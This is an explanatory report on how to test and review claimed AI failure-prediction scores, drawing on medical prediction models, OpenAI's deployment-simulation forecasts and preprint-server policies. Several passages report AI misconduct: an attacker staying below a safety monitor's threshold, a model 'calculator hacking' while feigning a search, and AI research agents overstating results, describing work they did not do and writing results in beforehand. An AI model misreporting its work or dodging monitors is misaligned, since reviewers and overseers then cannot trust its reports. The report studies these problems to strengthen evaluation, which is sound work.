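A hash of the formula can be part of a preregistration if the author publishes it with a reliable date before the outcomes exist. This proves that the formula already existed while keeping it secret until the trial ends. But an author could deposit hashes of several formulas, or register several privately, and reveal only the best performer, so a public plan is better.

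### How many failures a test needs

An old rule of thumb calls for at least 100 failures and 100 non-failures to validate a prediction model, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this a starting point but recommend calculating the number for each model. The researcher states the expected base rate, AUC and spread of predictions, then chooses how precise each result should be. Each measure requires its own sample size, and the study needs at least the largest of these. A free package for Stata and R, *pmvalsampsize*, does the calculation.

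For the covid-19 model, estimating the AUC to within about 0.05 either way required 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope required 949, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. If only 100 patients deteriorated, the observed risk at a given prediction could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points between studies, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The invented author should count runs, not sessions, and he has 160 runs, 8 of them bad. If the true AUC is 0.94 and 5% of runs go bad, the formula that Riley and colleagues use gives about 500 runs, 25 of them bad, to estimate the AUC to within 0.05. The more conservative Hanley-McNeil formula gives about 850. If the AUC on new runs is really 0.80, even the first formula gives about 1,600. To estimate the ratio of observed to expected failures to within about 25%, he would need roughly 1,470 runs, including 73 bad ones.

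Rare failures make this much harder. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would take about 100,000 sessions to see 100 failures, or 200 days at 500 sessions a day. If the failures are as bunched as in his current logs, those 100 would come from only about eight bad runs, and seeing 100 bad runs would take about 1.25 million sessions.

### What one person can afford

An independent researcher might object that only companies and hospitals can afford such tests. This is partly true, since a second AI system, a second labeller and thousands of extra runs can all cost money. But many of the steps cost the author little except time:

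- Report every formula, threshold and labelling rule tried.
- Repeat the existing test with whole runs held out, then with several time cutoffs.
- Run nested cross-validation or a bootstrap correction. For a simple score and 160 runs, an ordinary laptop is enough.
- Write a plan and register it. The six students explored the data, filled in both forms and trained a model in sessions of 90 minutes.
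- Log the frozen score silently on a system that is already running, and wait.
- Try the method on public data. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* uses records from Google and Alibaba computing clusters and from Backblaze hard disks, which would suit a score based on general telemetry. Runs from SWE-smith would suit a score for coding agents.

Waiting may not produce enough failures, but the author can still publish the wide margin of error and limit the claim to the system and period tested. Some independent researchers already do much of this. Mullett fixed his acceptable false-alarm rate before testing, and Gurov reran his analyses under stricter splits. Several of Gurov's earlier results failed the stricter checks, and he asked readers to stop citing them.

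## Independent replication and what it usually finds

Even a preregistered silent trial leaves one person in charge of the score, the labels and the analysis. Other people can check the work by reproduction, reanalysis or independent replication. Reproduction means rerunning the author's code on the author's data to see whether it gives the same numbers. Reanalysis means analyzing the same data with different choices, such as holding out whole runs or adding a simpler baseline. Independent replication means that people who had no part in developing the score test the claim on new data.

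| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What the author must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Misreported figures, and steps missing from the write-up | Mistakes built into the code or data | The data, the software versions and all the code, including data preparation |
| Reanalysis | Leakage, labels that overlap with the score, margins of error that ignore runs | Sessions missing from the log, and signals peculiar to one system | Raw telemetry with run IDs and times, the labelling rule, the exclusions and every formula tried |
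| Independent replication | Dependence on the author's system, labels or judgement | The reason for a poor result | The frozen formula or a working copy, the threshold, and exact definitions of the inputs and of failure |

Reproducing the hypothetical author's analysis would give the same AUC of 0.94 even if his score only relied on features specific to the eight bad runs. A reanalysis that held out whole runs could reveal this problem. Kapoor and Narayanan had to reanalyse the civil-war papers because rerunning the original code unchanged would have repeated the data leakage.

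A poor replication result is hard to interpret because the score may not work, the new team may have computed an input differently, or the new system may fail in different ways from the original. If the new team first runs its own software on the author's data and gets the original figure, a mistake in that software becomes much less likely.

An author who tests an unchanged score on someone else's system has done an external validation but not an independent replication, because the same person still decides which sessions count.

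### Disclosure and secrecy

The smallest useful release for the hypothetical author would be a table of 2,000 rows, one per session, listing the predicted probability, failure label, run and date. It would not include the formula or any user's text. A reader could use it to recompute the AUC, Brier score and calibration error, see that the failures come from eight runs, and resample whole runs to get a realistic margin of error.

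A replication requires the formula or a working copy of it, but not the logs, so an author can support one while keeping the logs private. An author who keeps the formula secret can still publish the scores and labels.

One argument for keeping a formula secret is that people could game it. A developer who knows that the score counts retries can make the agent record five retries as one call, which lowers the score without making the agent more reliable. An attacker who knows how a safety monitor works can try to stay below its threshold. This argument is strong for monitors that face attackers but weak for monitors that detect broken tools, because broken tools don't adapt to the formula.

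The other main argument is commercial, since a lone researcher may have nothing to sell except the formula. Kwon, for example, keeps part of the Collapse Index calculation proprietary. That is legitimate, but outsiders then have to trust the published figures, and the people relying on the score bear the consequences of any error. Neither argument justifies withholding the scores and labels from a finished test, which reveal little about the formula.

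### Testing without publishing the formula

A trusted third party can test a secret score. The author gives the tester a working copy under a confidentiality agreement, and the tester runs it on private logs and publishes only the results. Private data can also stay with their owners. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, four health systems each analysed their own patients' data and pooled only the results.

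With blind predictions, the author doesn't have to hand over even a working copy:

1. The tester collects new sessions, and someone labels them without seeing any scores.
2. The tester sends the author the telemetry without the labels, cut off at the moment of prediction.
3. The author returns a probability for every session by a fixed date.
4. The tester computes the metrics they agreed on beforehand and publishes them, whatever they are.

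The author should get only one attempt, so that he can't tune the score to the test. The tester should also send thousands of sessions and set a short deadline, to keep the author from reading them and guessing the outcomes himself. Even with these safeguards, outsiders can't see why the score works or when it might stop working.

### How medical prediction models fare

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence on outside tests of predictive models. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues followed 127 newly published models. A model had a 16% chance of being validated by entirely different authors within five years. They found external validations of any kind for 32 models, and the median AUC fell by 0.05. AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 of them and never rose by that much.

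The median fall was 0.04 when the validation shared authors with the original study and 0.05 when it didn't. The small difference suggests that testing on new data matters more than who does the testing, though the two kinds of team may have tested different models. Critics argued in a published letter that models need external validation only if they are worth validating. Skipping it is reasonable for a model nobody intends to use, but an author who claims to predict AI failures invites people to rely on the score.

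*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict when intensive-care patients would get worse. Only 84 studies (14.7%) included a test at a hospital that hadn't supplied development data, or were followed by one. In these tests, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

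The review includes external tests by the models' own developers as well as by outsiders. Of the validated studies, 83% used one or both of the same two public American datasets, so the evidence is less varied than you would expect from the number of studies. A model that does well on both datasets may still perform poorly at a hospital with different patients or record-keeping.

The largest collection is a registry at Tufts Medical Center of 1,382 models for heart disease and stroke. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) searched for later tests of these models and found 2,030 validations. One model had 94, but 58% had none. Of the validations that reported an AUC, 81% reported a lower one than the original. If the models had performed equally well on new patients, only about half would have been lower by chance.

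The models' discrimination fell more when the new patients were less like the original ones, by a median of 3.7% in closely related populations, 9.0% in related ones and 17.2% in distantly related ones. Only 53% of the validations reported any measure of calibration, which leaves much less evidence on whether the models' predicted probabilities stayed accurate.

Few studies use strong designs. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) found that only 51 of 1,063 studies (4.8%) combined prospective or trial data with a test on another population or a later period. Another 161 (15.1%) reported performance only on the development data.

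### Why several validations still leave uncertainty

One good external result is weak evidence of how well a model will perform in the next setting. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,603 validations of 469 models from the Tufts registry. It separated the chance variation within each study from τ, the standard deviation of a model's true AUC between settings, which averaged about 0.055 across the models.

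To predict the AUC in a new setting, they combine both sources of uncertainty:

95% prediction interval = average AUC ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average AUC across the settings tested so far. More tests reduce SE but not τ, so even with unlimited tests, a τ of 0.055 leaves a margin of about 0.11 either way.

Suppose an outside team tests the invented author's score on a new system and gets an AUC of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.03. The usual 95% interval, 0.74 to 0.86, applies only to that system. If τ is 0.055 for AI monitors too, the interval for the next system is 0.64 to 0.96, because both the tested system and the next one can differ from the average. Ten such tests averaging 0.80 would narrow the interval to 0.69 to 0.91, and more tests would hardly narrow it further.

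CRUSADE, a model that predicts major bleeding in heart patients, had an AUC of 0.82 (interval 0.77 to 0.87) in its first external validation. After eight more validations, the average AUC was 0.69. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89, so the model could be anything from useless to very good there.

Standard methods often understate this uncertainty. They set τ to zero when a model has only one validation, because τ can't be estimated from a single study, and they often estimate it as zero when there are only a few. About half of the 469 models had only one validation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore use a typical τ from the whole registry, and in their tests the resulting intervals contained the next study's AUC nearly as often as they should.

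AUC can fall in a new setting because the cases are more alike and so harder to tell apart, even if the model is just as accurate for individual cases. Some of the same researchers had earlier carried out 158 validations on data from clinical trials, which admit a narrower range of patients. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the narrower range explained about half of the drop. A monitor's AUC would fall in the same way on a log without easy cases such as automatic health checks.

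### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In its documents, the company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering about 38,500 hospital stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alarms in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

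Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also called their set-up hypothetical and their alarm threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but left the AUC unchanged. The hospital used the threshold, so it wasn't hypothetical, and it was within Epic's recommended range. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since adjusting a model to local patients can improve how well it ranks them by risk.

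Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs. But the researchers objected that outsiders couldn't examine the confidential documents on its performance. An accompanying editorial asked developers of more complex models to either publish performance figures, variables and settings or provide code and data on request.

Much of the disagreement came from how each side labeled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered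 to patients.

In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) computed the first version's AUC for 77,582 stays. It was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped at the point where patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.47 when they also stopped at the first sign that clinicians suspected it. Early predictions are based on less information, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the choice of cut-off alone changed the AUC by much more than the difference between Epic's figures and Wong's.

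The model's AUC also varied by hospital, from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all the outside tests that Tuttle and colleagues cite, so at least one test matched the top of Epic's range.

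Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that addressed several criticisms of the first and allowed hospitals to retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The favourable result is more convincing because the researchers included Wong and Singh, who had criticised the first version.

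All four health systems had retrained the model, so the study can't show how well the model works without local data. Clinicians also saw the model's alarms, which may have influenced who was recorded as having sepsis, although recorded rates stayed close to their earlier levels. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or raise far more false alarms.

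Epic's other tools show that a developer's figures can hold up. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of five of them.

| Tool | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
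| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death or a move to intensive care, did almost as well as Epic had reported. A narrower range of patients may partly explain the drop for the end-of-life index. Two of its three tests covered only people with cancer and gave AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, on adults aged 65 or older, gave 0.82.

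### Does the researcher matter more than the method?

In 2014 Martin Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall combined 600 results from 42 studies of software defect prediction, which estimates which parts of a program contain bugs, to find out what explained the differences in performance. The research group accounted for 31% of the variation and the choice of algorithm for 1.3%. They concluded that it mattered more who did the work than what they did, and recommended blind analysis and more joint studies between groups.

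Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2016. They pointed out that research groups tend to reuse the same datasets and measurements of code, such as its length or how often it changes. If one group always studies an easy dataset and gets AUCs around 0.90, while another always studies a hard one and gets 0.70, you can't tell from the results whether the group or the dataset made the difference. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues reduced this overlap, they found that the research group mattered less than the type of code measurement.

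The reanalysis greatly weakens the case that researchers' biases drove the results, but it doesn't rule bias out. In a single-author framework, one person supplied the system, the telemetry, the labels and the score, so the author's influence overlaps completely with that of the data. To separate them, an outside team could apply the score to the author's logs while the author makes blind predictions for the outside team's logs. If both do well on the author's logs and badly on the outside team's, the data are the more likely explanation. If only the author does well on both sets, the formula may depend on judgements that the write-up leaves out.

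### How far medical rates carry over to AI

Subtracting the median AUC drop for medical models, 0.05, from the hypothetical author's 0.94 gives 0.89, but this is not a reliable estimate for a new system. If his score only identifies the bad runs he already had, its AUC on new runs will be about 0.5. The medical averages also cover only models that somebody chose to test, which may be better or worse than the rest.

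There are reasons to expect AI frameworks to lose more performance on replication than sepsis models do. AI failure usually has no published definition, while sepsis does. Developers can also replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a hospital's patient population usually changes more slowly. Dubey's monitor failed on another language model until he recalibrated it, but a single transfer can't establish a typical loss.

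Replicating an AI monitor could be much cheaper than a medical replication. Two teams can run the same agent on the same tasks, which is impossible with patients, and they can generate thousands of new sessions in days.

The direction of the medical results probably carries over to AI frameworks better than the size does. Performance usually falls on new data, and falls further when the new setting is less like the original one. Outsiders are also unlikely to test AI frameworks more often than medical models, since medicine has had established methods and reporting standards for such tests for years.

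### Forecasts from a laboratory's own traffic

Large laboratories also publish claims that outsiders can't fully check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements, and the share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, they compare the forecast with the rate in real traffic.

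These are forecasts of how often failures will happen, not which conversations will fail, so AUC doesn't apply. But like risk scores, they need to be compared with a simple baseline. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The result didn't support the hypothesis. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average.

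The simulation did better when rates changed substantially, beating the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also had a better average score than forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a no-change forecast could have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

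The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results used to judge them, and they reported both the failed hypothesis and the 21-fold error. They also disclosed that they changed the forecasting method after GPT-5.4's release. Blinding still protected against tuning to the results, but no one could have read these forecasts before the launch.

OpenAI also controlled the conversations, the grading and the final rates. The same grading procedure produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so a type of misbehaviour it missed would be absent from both. The forecast could then look accurate even if the true rate was much higher. An outside team could check this by grading a sample of the real traffic with its own methods.

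Outsiders can at least make their own forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI had expected worse results, because people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive ones and because habits have changed since the conversations took place.

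An outsider who makes a forecast from WildChat can't tell whether it was right, because only OpenAI can measure the rates in its private traffic. It could solve much of this problem by publishing dated forecasts before each launch and letting an independent auditor measure what happened afterwards.

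## How reviewers weigh such claims

Reviewers usually have to judge a framework before anyone has replicated it. In medicine, journal referees and systematic reviewers have detailed tools for checking how researchers built and tested a predictive model. Preprint servers and forums rarely check metrics, so a paper's acceptance or rejection there is weak evidence about its AUC.

### PROBAST+AI

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for assessing studies that develop or test prediction models. Its designers made it for medical models, but most of its questions suit an AI monitor equally well. It has 34 questions, 16 about how the researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. Both sets of questions cover the same four domains: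 participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

Reviewers answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a single "no" or "probably no" put the whole domain at high risk of bias. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, the overall risk is low only if every domain is at low risk, and high if any domain is at high risk.

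The table applies the four domains to the invented author's write-up. The domain descriptions follow *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*.

| Domain | What it covers | The invented write-up | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Where the data came from and whether they are representative | 2,000 sessions from one system, with no list of exclusions | Unclear |
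| Predictors | How the researchers defined the inputs, and whether these are available when the model is used | Telemetry, with no account of when each signal becomes final | Unclear |
| Outcome | How and when the researchers determined the outcome | No labelling rule | Unclear |
| Analysis | Sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting | All failures from eight runs, and no mention of held-out data | High |

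The ratings are the same for development and evaluation, so overall there is high concern about the quality of the development and a high risk of bias in the reported performance.

The author could improve three of the ratings by describing work he has already done. If he publishes a sound labelling rule, a list of exclusions and the time at which each signal becomes final, those domains could move to low risk. Eight bad runs are too few, so the analysis would remain at high risk unless he collected more, even if he held out whole runs.

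A high rating means that the study's design could have distorted the AUC, not that the AUC is wrong, and it doesn't show how large any distortion is. The overall rating is also crude. *Causal-Audit* would probably be rated high too, because its designers chose the diagnostics after exploring the later test cases, yet its evidence is far better than the invented author's. Readers learn more from the answers in each domain than from the overall rating.

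*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many of the studies it reviewed were older and didn't report what the AI questions cover. The ratings would mostly have reflected missing information rather than demonstrated bias. Three of the invented author's four ratings also result from missing information, so a reviewer should ask him for the details before concluding that he did anything wrong.

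PROBAST+AI also has separate ratings for applicability, meaning how well the data, predictors and outcome match the reviewer's own question. An operator who runs the same agent on the same tasks might have little concern about the invented author's data. An operator with a different language model and different tools would have high concern, however carefully the author had done the analysis.

### Reporting checklists

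TRIPOD+AI and REFORMS, both published in 2024, are checklists of what authors should report. TRIPOD+AI has 27 items for clinical prediction models, including how the researchers defined the outcome, how they chose the sample size, and whether they share their data and code. Kapoor, Narayanan and others wrote REFORMS for any science that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions cover topics such as leakage, uncertainty and how far the results generalise.

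A completed reporting checklist is evidence of openness, but the reviewer still has to judge the methods, because an author can complete the checklist perfectly and still have a bad study. The invented author, for example, could satisfy TRIPOD+AI's items on sample size and validation by writing that he had eight bad runs and held out no data. That would be an improvement, because a reviewer could then see the weakness at once.

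REFORMS fits an AI safety framework better than a checklist designed for patient data, because the framework scores an agent's sessions. If an author has time for only one document, the table of scores, labels, runs and dates would be more useful than either checklist.

### arXiv

arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, mathematics and physics, screens submissions but doesn't peer-review them. Its moderators are volunteers with expertise in the subject. They consider whether a paper is original, of scholarly interest and in the right category, and they don't give authors feedback on the science. A moderator can approve a framework without anyone having recomputed its AUC.

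Since January 21, 2026, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Before that, an email address from a research institution was enough. Endorsers should know the author or look at the paper, but arXiv doesn't expect them to read it in detail or verify it, so an endorsement is no evidence that the results are right.

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they report any significant use, and each author is responsible for everything in the paper. In May 2026 404 Media reported the penalty for authors who clearly haven't checked a language model's output, as described by Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section. They face a one-year ban, and a peer-reviewed venue must then accept their later papers before arXiv will. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). He said the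 peer-review requirement applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three accepted papers. A moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

The evidence has to be incontrovertible. Dietterich's examples include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the language model to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. If the table were about a risk score, an author who deleted the instruction but kept the data would have a plausible AUC that nobody had measured. arXiv can use the rule to catch careless authors, but not to detect an invented result in a tidy paper. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban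 but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv also limited every author to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit mainly affects people who publish many frameworks and makes little difference to someone with one well-tested framework.

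Other servers have similar rules. SocArXiv, a social science server, accepts some uses of AI if authors document them. Under SocOpen's *AI policy*, moderators can reject a paper if its authors don't disclose their use of AI or if their disclosure is implausible.

### What a Zenodo identifier certifies

Many independent authors use Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN. Zenodo gives every upload a DOI, the same type of permanent identifier that journals use for their articles. Readers can use it to find and cite a particular version and see when the author published it.

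A DOI doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the work, that the data are real or that the metrics are correct. Zenodo also hosts documents that aren't research papers, such as *Open Letter* (2026), in which an independent researcher criticises arXiv's endorsement rule. The letter has a publication date and version number, as a dataset would.

The Collapse Index has a Zenodo DOI for its core method, which helps readers find the original definition but isn't evidence for its AUCs. A DOI is more useful for showing when a formula and test plan were preregistered.

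### Two rejections on LessWrong

LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI safety, automatically rejected Kwon's post on the Collapse Index, citing its rule "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work." Kwon had disclosed using a language model for light editing and compression, and wrote that the framework, experiments and interpretation were his own.

The site rejected a post on SEED 4.1 under the same rule. SEED 4.1 is a short text that is supposed to change how a model reasons without retraining it. Its author ran 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test of AI safety, on a small Mistral model. The share of harmful responses reportedly fell from a little over half to under 2%. The author released the code and invited others to repeat the test, which needs only one graphics card and a few hours.

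Both rejections were based on how the text was written, and neither notice includes a recalculated AUC or a rerun of HarmBench. To find out whether the Collapse Index beats confidence on AG News, a reader can use Kwon's released rows, which are far better evidence than the rejection. A reader of the SEED post should check how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would also produce no harmful responses.

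The rule is still understandable, because moderators can apply it in seconds, while rerunning an experiment takes hours. But whether a paper is rejected under it shouldn't count for much in judging the result.

### Advice for authors who worked with a language model

The best-known advice for such authors comes from eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a LessWrong post published under a pseudonym. It is addressed to people who believe they have made a discovery with a language model's help, and it recommends three steps:

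1. Give the work to a different, leading model in a fresh account, without revealing that it is yours, and ask for a critical analysis. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, preregister a test that could prove it wrong, and run the test.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version you can, link to the plan, data and analysis, and politely ask for feedback.

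The post also lists words that often appear in mistaken claims of a breakthrough, including "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". The list is a prompt for authors to check their own work. It would be a poor filter for reviewers because it would have excluded Mullett's careful study of "recursive collapse".

Several commenters thought the second step set too narrow a standard. Charlie Steiner objected that people can do science without a hypothesis, an experiment or public preregistration, for instance by making observations, building equipment or finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions. He worried that readers would feel the standard was meant to exclude them. He would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

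Another commenter pointed out that a hypothesis can be novel and testable but still worthless, as a claim about how many people are in a room would be. The commenter thought authors should first find out whether anyone in the field considers the problem important.

eggsyntax agreed with much of this but kept the standard. Many of the texts behind the post were too vague to make any prediction, and if the advice allowed exceptions, their authors would assume that the exceptions applied to them. The post also stresses that using a language model is no reason in itself to dismiss an idea.

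Steiner's objection is right about science in general but has less force for risk scores. "This score predicts failures" is already a quantitative claim about future cases, so it is fair to ask for a test on future cases. It would be unfair to ask the same of an author who only describes patterns in old logs and doesn't call them predictions.

### How reliable is AI-written research?

Reviewers have good reason to check AI-written results closely. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Their write-ups overstated the results.

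Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the same problem in a larger test, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. They gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a research integrity check. Most often, the models described work they hadn't done. Some papers also contained figures that didn't match the models' logs, and two systems each produced two papers with results written in beforehand.

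A reviewer who read only those papers could have missed all of this. The equivalent problem for a risk score would be an AUC that doesn't match the author's files or that nobody calculated. If a language model ran and summarised the analysis, the author may not know about the problem. Recomputing the AUC from the released scores and labels would catch a wrong figure, and comparing a few rows with the raw logs could reveal invented rows.

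Honest AI-written research can also be poor. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents' failings included poor judgement about what is worth publishing and unproductive responses to flaws in the design. Two papers are a small sample, and people reviewing work on their own question may prefer their own approach. But the reviews and logs are public, so readers can judge whether the rejections were fair.

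AI-written work in mathematics can be correct and important. *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, an article from the Polish radio station RMF's site RMF24, reports that people without advanced training now use AI to solve hard problems. Mathematicians quoted in the article complain that these papers are often badly explained, even when the solution is right. Still, a reader or a computer can check a proof from its text, whoever wrote it, whereas checking an AUC requires data outside the paper. An AI-written framework can therefore earn the same trust only if the author releases enough of those data.

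### Should AI review the papers?

Some reviewers rely on AI because there are so many submissions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that nobody can look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the best. At least one researcher who endorses new arXiv authors runs their drafts through an automated review first. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* used ChatGPT to help find the relevant methods and draft the PROBAST+AI ratings, while two people reviewed every rating and a third settled disagreements.

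The main objection is that a model's verdict can depend on the model and the prompt. Commenters tried the first step of eggsyntax's advice in 2025. One submitted an essay, deliberately written to read like a crank's work, arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, while GPT-5 was more critical. Another asked GPT-5 Pro to compare a long, AI-generated text with several well-known essays, and the model ranked the generated text first. With a different prompt, the same commenter got the model to classify the text as the work of a crank. These are anecdotes about older models, but they show why an author shouldn't cite a favourable AI review as support.

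In the newer Carnegie Mellon test, GPT-6 Astra judged the papers. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research every time, but with its verdicts on scientific quality in only around two thirds of cases. A reader can't tell how much of that agreement was chance without knowing how many papers each side approved. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine contestants, and it gave its own papers the best results, with 11 of 15 passing the integrity check. It may have been the most honest system, but a judge from another developer would have made that conclusion more convincing.

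AI reviewers are probably most useful for narrow tasks whose results a person can verify, and much less useful for judging whether the framework is any good. An agent with the author's files could recompute the metrics, search for duplicate sessions and repeat the test with whole runs held out. The human reviewer could then inspect the code and numbers behind its conclusions.

### Authorship as a filter

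The best argument for considering who wrote a paper is that reviewers don't have time to read everything. A one-hour review of each paper submitted to arXiv in September 2026 would have taken about 250 people working full time. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

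E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* describes how the site's volunteer editors at first published some partly AI-written articles because the articles contained worthwhile insights. After a few years, the editor-in-chief was sick of reading such prose and missed helping authors who had good ideas but expressed them badly.

The argument against filtering by authorship is that it can exclude sound work and let bad work through. An endorsement requirement favours people who already know someone in the field. The *Open Letter*, by an independent researcher, proposed that arXiv provisionally accept papers without an endorsement and review them itself. arXiv replied that it couldn't make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

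Checking affiliation also wouldn't have caught some of the clearest errors. The four civil-war papers with data leakage appeared in leading political science journals, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model before outsiders published a much lower AUC. Mullett and Gurov, both independent researchers, reported results that counted against their own work.

A busy reviewer can reasonably use authorship to decide what to read first, but should then judge the paper on its evidence. A better first filter would be something any author can provide, such as a file of scores and labels. An author could fabricate the file, but the reviewer would have something to check. arXiv's submission limit is similarly fairer than its endorsement rule because it depends on what authors do rather than whom they know.

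### Updating on a self-report and on an independent test

A reviewer can update their belief in a claim with the same calculation that corrects a prediction for a new base rate. The reviewer starts with a prior probability that the claim is true, converts it to odds, and multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The numbers below are illustrative.

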